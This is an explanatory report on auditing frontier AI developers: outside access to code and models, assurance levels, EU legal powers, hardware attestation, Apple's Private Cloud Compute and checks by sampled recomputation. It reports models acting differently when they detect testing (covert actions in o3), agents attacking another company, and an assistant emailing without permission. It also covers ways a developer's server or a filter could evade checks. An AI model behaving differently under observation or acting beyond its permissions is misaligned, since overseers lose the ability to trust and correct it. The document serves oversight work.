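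A close equivalent of the Huawei problem arises in AI with ordinary code, such as the harness and the serving software. An auditor can ask for a reproducible build and compare the result with the program on the servers. Weights are harder to verify. The auditor can compare hashes to check that the file on a server is the one that training produced, but confirming that the stated data and code produced it would mean training the model again. Because repeated runs can produce different weights, a mismatch would not show that the stated data or code was wrong.

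Confidentiality slowed the correction of errors in these cases. NASA's published appendix omits the number of tasks in the Camry's software, which Barr's slides made public. Adams's findings about FST stayed under a protective order until a news organisation intervened. AI developers have stronger reasons for secrecy than Toyota had, because a thief who copied the weights could run the model. A secure room protects the weights, but a court or regulator would also have to decide in advance which findings the inspectors may publish.

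Causes are easier to prove in AI audits than they were in the Toyota case. Nobody could make a Camry accelerate on its own without tampering with it, so NHTSA and Barr argued over probabilities. If an assistant sends an unrequested email in 12% of runs, an auditor has a 99% chance of seeing it at least once in 36 runs, and can then replace one component after another. Auditors should still specify whether they are claiming that a component could cause the behaviour, that it probably caused one incident, or that it raises the rate by a measured amount. NASA, Barr and the transportation secretary seemed to contradict each other partly because they made different kinds of claim.

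Adams found a function that dropped data, and anyone who reads the function can work out exactly when it does so. An auditor could not get so exact an answer about a learned grader that had come to ignore the same data. No function would show the omission, so the auditor could only estimate its effect by testing many samples, as Matthews and colleagues did.

Reading code can expose weak safeguards around a learned component. Toyota's fail-safes ran inside the software task whose failure they were meant to catch. An AI agent would have a similar weakness if its permission check stopped working when the agent's main process crashed, or if the check relied on the agent's own rating of the risk. An auditor can find either flaw by reading the harness code, then disable the check and test whether the agent can still act without permission, for example by sending an email.

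## Outside access to AI developers' code, and proof that it is the code in use

Barr and Adams could read source code because of lawsuits and court orders. Until recently, outsiders who tested AI systems had almost nothing comparable. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, compared the access that eight AI companies gave to external testers. OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai gave the most access, letting testers query a base model or a "helpful-only" model, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. Google DeepMind's testers could query Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters off, and Anthropic's testers worked through its API. The institute found no mention of external testing at Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba. None of the entries mentions source code. Several rely on the companies' own survey answers, so they are more likely to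 overstate access than understate it.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, report that two outside organisations also had little time with Claude Sonnet 4.5, less than a week. They propose describing access by what a tester can do with the model, what the developer discloses about it, and how long the tester has. Their lowest level, AL1, combines black-box access with minimal information. AL2 combines grey-box access with substantial information, and AL3 combines white-box access with comprehensive information. The information can include deployment settings and details of safeguards, so a tester at AL3 could learn a lot about a stack without reading its code. That may be enough to measure dangerous capabilities, which is what the levels are designed for, but not to trace a behaviour to a component.

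Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that even measurement now requires more than queries, because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Apollo, which tests models for deception, worked with OpenAI on o3. When researchers removed reasoning about being tested from o3's chain of thought, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. An ordinary API doesn't let testers edit the chain of thought. The article asks for access to raw chains of thought, activations, fine-tuning, relevant tools and models with fewer safeguards, but not to source code.

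By September, Apollo Research was asking for access equivalent to an employee's. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a model can cause harm inside the company developing it long before release, and that many risks depend as much on the controls around a model as on the model itself. Tests of a finished model reveal little about harm before release or about those controls.

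### Auditors inside the companies

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has had several kinds of access to AI developers. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined part of an Anthropic risk report, drew on evidence that included a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. After OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated at OpenAI's offices. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had two days on site at first and six in total. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, although they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than human researchers'. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents'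 results were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

In October, METR proposed that evaluators should ideally have the same access to infrastructure and code, including training code, as an employee studying similar questions. Anthropic and OpenAI have since let outside assessors into their offices on various terms. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for METR on 15 October, and CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives details. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. The table compares three of the arrangements. Its last two columns draw on Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, with Mother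 Jones as the source for the limits on Apollo.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Internal systems, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk assessors | Agreed parts of training, evaluation and internal use | A few models, raw chains of thought, selected evaluations, transcripts and safety documents |
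| Main limits | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | OpenAI selects the staff whom assessors may interview, and may withhold information for security, commercial or technical reasons | OpenAI decides on requests for more access |
| Publication | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto findings | Apollo may explain the conditions and limits of its work | OpenAI may request redactions, and results on internal-only models stay unpublished |

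According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI lists source code among the resources that assessors may receive, depending on "what each evaluation needs". Transluce doesn't include source code in its own terms and says its access is not comparable to an employee's. At Anthropic, METR presumably can't see some of the model's code, because it is barred from access to model architecture.

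Critics have also objected to restrictions on talking to staff. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, notes in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of OpenAI's assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. Those messages could matter as much as code to an auditor investigating why an engineer changed a grader. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen its assessments. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the programme but concludes that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

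### Four levels of assurance

The confidence an audit deserves depends on what the auditors could check for themselves. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) divides audits of the most advanced developers into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Auditors at the lowest level mostly have to accept the company's statements without checking them, while those at the highest should be able to detect deliberate deception.

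| Level | Time | What auditors can examine | What they could still miss | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several model versions through an API, with filters on or off, and some internal information | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems | Possible now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some model internals, samples of training logs and data, all safeguards, records of decisions, staff | Problems in parts they didn't sample, sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
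| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models from the inside, training data, detailed logs, and any system, process or decision | Compromised monitoring or hardware | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, with tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027 |

AAL-1 and AAL-2 don't specifically require access to source code, although AAL-2 auditors may remove and examine every safeguard, which could involve reading a filter's code. At AAL-3, the right to examine any system would have to include the training code, reward code and infrastructure. METR's arrangement at Anthropic goes well beyond AAL-1, but it can't meet AAL-3 while METR has no access to the model architecture.

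Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They very roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at the higher levels several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. Their dates for both levels assumed that significant investment would begin soon.

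Several of the missing tools would help auditors check code against what actually happened. Auditors at AAL-3 would need a cryptographic "proof of training", which shows how a developer produced its weights, and an account of computing power complete enough to reveal large undisclosed training runs. AAL-4 would add logs that nobody can alter unnoticed and evidence from the chips about what they were running. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to take some chips apart to look for tampering. OpenMined, which develops privacy software, has tried one building block with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. They used protected areas on Nvidia chips, where each side can contribute to a test without exposing its secrets. So far this has worked only on small systems outside production.

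### Legal powers to demand code

All these arrangements depend on the developer's consent. The EU AI Act gives public authorities two powers to obtain source code without it. Article 74 concerns high-risk AI systems, such as those that help to select job applicants or assess creditworthiness. A national market surveillance authority can obtain the source code of such a system by making a reasoned request, but only if it meets both of these conditions:

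- It needs the code to assess whether the system complies with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.
- It has exhausted testing, auditing and checks based on the provider's data and documentation, or these have proved insufficient.

The authority would therefore normally start with the documentation and datasets, which it can obtain under the same article. Article 74 would probably not help with the office assistant's email to the supplier, because summarising web pages isn't a high-risk use.

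Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission's AI Office evaluate general-purpose AI models, including those behind most chat assistants. The Office can do this to check whether a provider complies with the Act, if the information it has already requested is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks at EU level, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. It must first consult the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states. The Commission can request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons and set a deadline. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

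Article 92 is broader than Article 74 because, within an evaluation, the Commission does not have to treat access to source code as a last resort. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. But neither article gives researchers or customers a right to read the code, and the authorities must protect trade secrets in what they receive.

In the United States, Illinois takes a different approach in SB 315, which provides for audits from 2028. A duty to undergo an audit doesn't necessarily give the auditor a right to source code. An auditor following Brundage and colleagues' AAL-1, for example, could finish without seeing any source code.

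Trade agreements limit when governments can demand source code. Article 19.16 of the agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada forbids each country from requiring companies from the other two to give access to their source code as a condition for selling or using the software. Regulators and courts may still demand the code for a specific investigation, inspection or legal proceeding if they guard against unauthorised disclosure. Canada could therefore ask an American developer for the code involved in one incident, but a Canadian law requiring every foreign developer to deposit its code before selling an AI product would probably breach the agreement. The ban also covers algorithms expressed in source code. The agreement defines an algorithm as a sequence of steps, which doesn't clearly describe a file of trained weights.

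### The dispute over disclosure

The best argument for giving auditors code is that some faults leave no clear trace in a model's answers. For example, nobody had noticed from the models' outputs that OpenAI's graders received the chain of thought, but an auditor with the reward code could have checked.

Developers object that reviewers could reveal trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators who work for several companies might unintentionally pass on what they have learned. A person familiar with past dealings told Reuters, in the article that CNA published, that information companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. This overlap makes the problem hard to avoid. Access also raises a security concern, because somebody who knows how a filter works and which requests it misses can get past it more easily. Supervising visitors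 also takes up the time of employees with the relevant expertise.

These objections are weaker for some parts of the stack than for others. OpenAI and Google already publish the harnesses of their coding agents, so they would find it hard to argue that outsiders may not read such code. Training code and filters are more sensitive, and for these Brundage and colleagues suggest methods from company mergers, in which a separate team reads confidential documents in an isolated environment and reports only its conclusions. Barr's team read Toyota's code in a similar way. To discourage secrecy, Brundage and colleagues also recommend that auditors draw an adverse inference if a company withholds access without adequate justification.

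Another objection is that testing is sufficient. Google made a similar claim in 2021, which Casper and colleagues quote in arguing against relying on black-box audits. Testing has the advantage over reading code that it measures the whole product, including its learned components. Without knowing how the harness works, testers can establish, for example, that an assistant sends an unrequested email in 12% of runs, a figure they could not get from the code alone.

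Test results apply only to conditions like those of the test, and Apollo's experiment with o3 shows that a model's belief about those conditions can nearly double the rate of misbehaviour. This result supports deeper access to the model more than access to code, because the researchers edited the model's reasoning and not its software. An auditor needs the code to learn why the behaviour occurs, whether a safeguard would work in untested situations, or what the developer runs internally.

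More access will not help if the auditors lack time to use it. METR's investigators already had more material than they could read in six days. The harness of OpenAI's Codex alone had about 1.12 million lines of code in July 2026, which would take one person about 112 days to read at 10,000 lines a day. The methods described earlier, such as slicing and call graphs, can reduce the amount of code to read, but an auditor needs permission to run them on the developer's machines.

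### Matching reviewed code to a running server

An auditor who has read the code still has to confirm that the product runs it. This requires evidence that the program was built from that code, that the server runs that program, and that the answers users receive come from that server.

A reproducible build lets an auditor check that a software package was built from the source code they reviewed. The British reviewers of Huawei's equipment lacked one. Harnesses written in Python need little or no compilation, but the auditor still has to rebuild the whole package with the library versions in its lock file, because a changed library can alter the program's behaviour as much as a change to the developer's own code.

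A signed log records the hash of every version the developer releases. In an append-only log, each new state depends on all the earlier entries, so deleting or changing an old entry would produce a mismatch with copies that other people have saved. The developer's signature prevents it from later denying that it published an entry. If auditors and customers compare their copies, they would notice if the developer had given them different lists. But the log doesn't show which version a particular server is running, or whether that version is in the log at all.

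Attestation is meant to close that gap. When a server with suitable hardware starts, it hashes each program before loading it and combines the results into one measurement:

m_new = H(m_old, H(program))

where H is the hash function, m_old is the measurement so far and m_new is the updated one. If the server loads an operating system, a model server and a filter in that order, changing any of the three changes the final measurement. The auditor sends the server a random number, and a protected part of the chip signs that number together with the measurement, using a secret key. The auditor checks the signature against a certificate from the chip's manufacturer, and compares the measurement with the one expected for the reviewed software. The random number prevents the server from replaying an old answer.

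Attestation depends on the hardware keeping its key secret. Anyone who extracts the key can sign a measurement of the approved software while running something else. Attestation also covers only what the server measures. If the office assistant's harness starts with approved code and then downloads its approval list from another machine, an engineer could change "ask" to "allow" for the email function without affecting the measurement. To detect the change, the server would have to measure the list as well, or the measured code would have to reject any list without an approved signature.

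### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple has used signed logs and attestation together in a product that serves the public. Private Cloud Compute, which it announced in June 2024, runs AI models for requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or another Apple device. Apple designed it to protect users' data, including from Apple's own staff. A request goes through these steps:

1. Before a version of the server software can handle requests, Apple records its measurement in a public append-only log.
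2. A server starts with Apple's signed software, and a secure part of its chip vouches for the measurement and for the server's public encryption key.
3. The user's device checks that the measurement is in the log.
4. The device encrypts the request so that only servers that passed the check can decrypt it.

If an engineer installed an unlisted version on a server, the device would refuse to send that server a readable request. The device makes this check before every request, whether or not an auditor visits. In most other auditing arrangements, an auditor can at best discover afterwards that the wrong software was running.

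Outside researchers can download the published software images, examine them and run them in a virtual environment on a Mac. Apple has also released the source code of some components important for security. For the rest, researchers have to analyse compiled programs, as the team that studied diesel engines did. Their problem is nearly the opposite of the Huawei one, because they can identify the program that runs but can't read all of its source. Apple's original description allowed up to 90 days between logging a version and publishing its image, so a version could be in use for weeks before anybody outside could inspect it.

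Apple designs the chips, writes the software and issues the certificates. A sceptic must therefore trust Apple not to certify a server that reports a false measurement, although Apple has added safeguards, such as having an independent observer present while the hardware is prepared. Private Cloud Compute is also designed to protect privacy, for which a list of permitted programs is good evidence. If one of its models gave dangerous advice, an auditor could use the log to help find the software that produced the answer, but not to learn why the model gave that advice.

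### Frequent releases and remote switches

A similar system for ChatGPT or Claude would have to handle much faster change. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. One cause, which they call configuration drift, is that the developer changes a prompt, a filter threshold, a routing rule or the available tools while the model stays the same. They propose reviewing slow-changing matters such as governance once or twice a year, holding extra reviews after major releases and incidents, and monitoring the fastest-changing parts automatically.

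Logging every version is easier than reviewing every version. An automated build can add a hash to a log in seconds, so the record would be complete even with ten releases a day. If an incident occurred, the auditor could recover the exact code and examine it. To prove that each version had been reviewed before release, the developer would need either slower releases or automated checks, such as a static analyser that confirms after every change that the software cannot send an email without approval.

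Server-side switches pose a different problem because they change what the code does without a release. A service with 20 on-off switches has 1,048,576 possible configurations, and an experiment may give two users different ones at the same time. The developer could keep a signed record of each request that includes the switch settings, the hash of the system prompt and the name of the model. For the office assistant, the record would show which settings applied when it emailed the supplier. Slicing could also exclude switches that can't affect the behaviour.

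Many products also run on computers that belong to other companies. Anthropic serves Claude on several kinds of chip and through several outside cloud services, and each combination of chip and service would need its own attestation. If even one server lacked it, some users would have no proof that the audited code was the code handling their requests.

### Recomputing a sample of answers

Where hardware can't provide the evidence, an auditor can check the system's answers instead. The developer records each request with its full context, the sampling settings, the random numbers used to pick tokens, and the answer. It then publishes a hash of the records, so that any later change to them can be detected. After that, the auditor picks some records at random, runs the same requests through the reviewed software and weights, and compares the results with the recorded answers. The auditor picks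 only after the hash is published because a developer that knew the choice in advance could prepare those records and ignore the rest.

If 1% of answers came from a different model, an auditor who sampled about 300 answers at random would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If 0.1% did, the auditor would need about 3,000 answers for the same chance. These figures hold only if the auditor can recognise a substituted answer, which is difficult because the same model can give different answers on different chips.

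The differences arise from rounding, as in Anthropic's case of mismatched precision. Even at the same precision, the order of additions can affect the result. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000 twice and ends with 1,000. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 8, then rounds 1,008 to 1,010. Different chips divide long sums in different ways, and even one chip may change the order when it handles more requests at once.

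Most such differences are too small to matter, but some can change which token is chosen when two have almost equal scores. After one different token, the rest of the answer may differ too, so comparing whole answers would produce many false alarms. The auditor should instead give the reference model the recorded answer one token at a time. At each position, the auditor checks whether the model would have produced the recorded token, given the same preceding text and random numbers, so an early difference doesn't affect the comparison of later tokens.

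Suppose the reference model agrees with an honest server on 98% of tokens and with a server running a compressed version of the model on 95%. An auditor would need about 585 tokens from each server to tell them apart reliably, by the formula used earlier for misrouted requests. Tokens in the same answer are not fully independent, so in practice the auditor would want more tokens, taken from many different answers. Still, the test takes little effort compared with an inspection. Brundage and colleagues include a related method at AAL-2, where auditors would develop statistical signatures to confirm that the model they audited is the one in use.

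Tolerance for rounding also makes some dishonest changes hard to detect. A server running a modified model that agreed with the original on 97.9% of tokens would be very hard to distinguish from an honest one. If a model behaved differently only on rare requests, the sample might not include any of them. The auditor also depends on the developer to record what it actually sent to users. The auditor could test this by submitting some requests through ordinary customer accounts and looking for the exact answers in the records, as long as the developer can't tell which accounts belong to the auditor.
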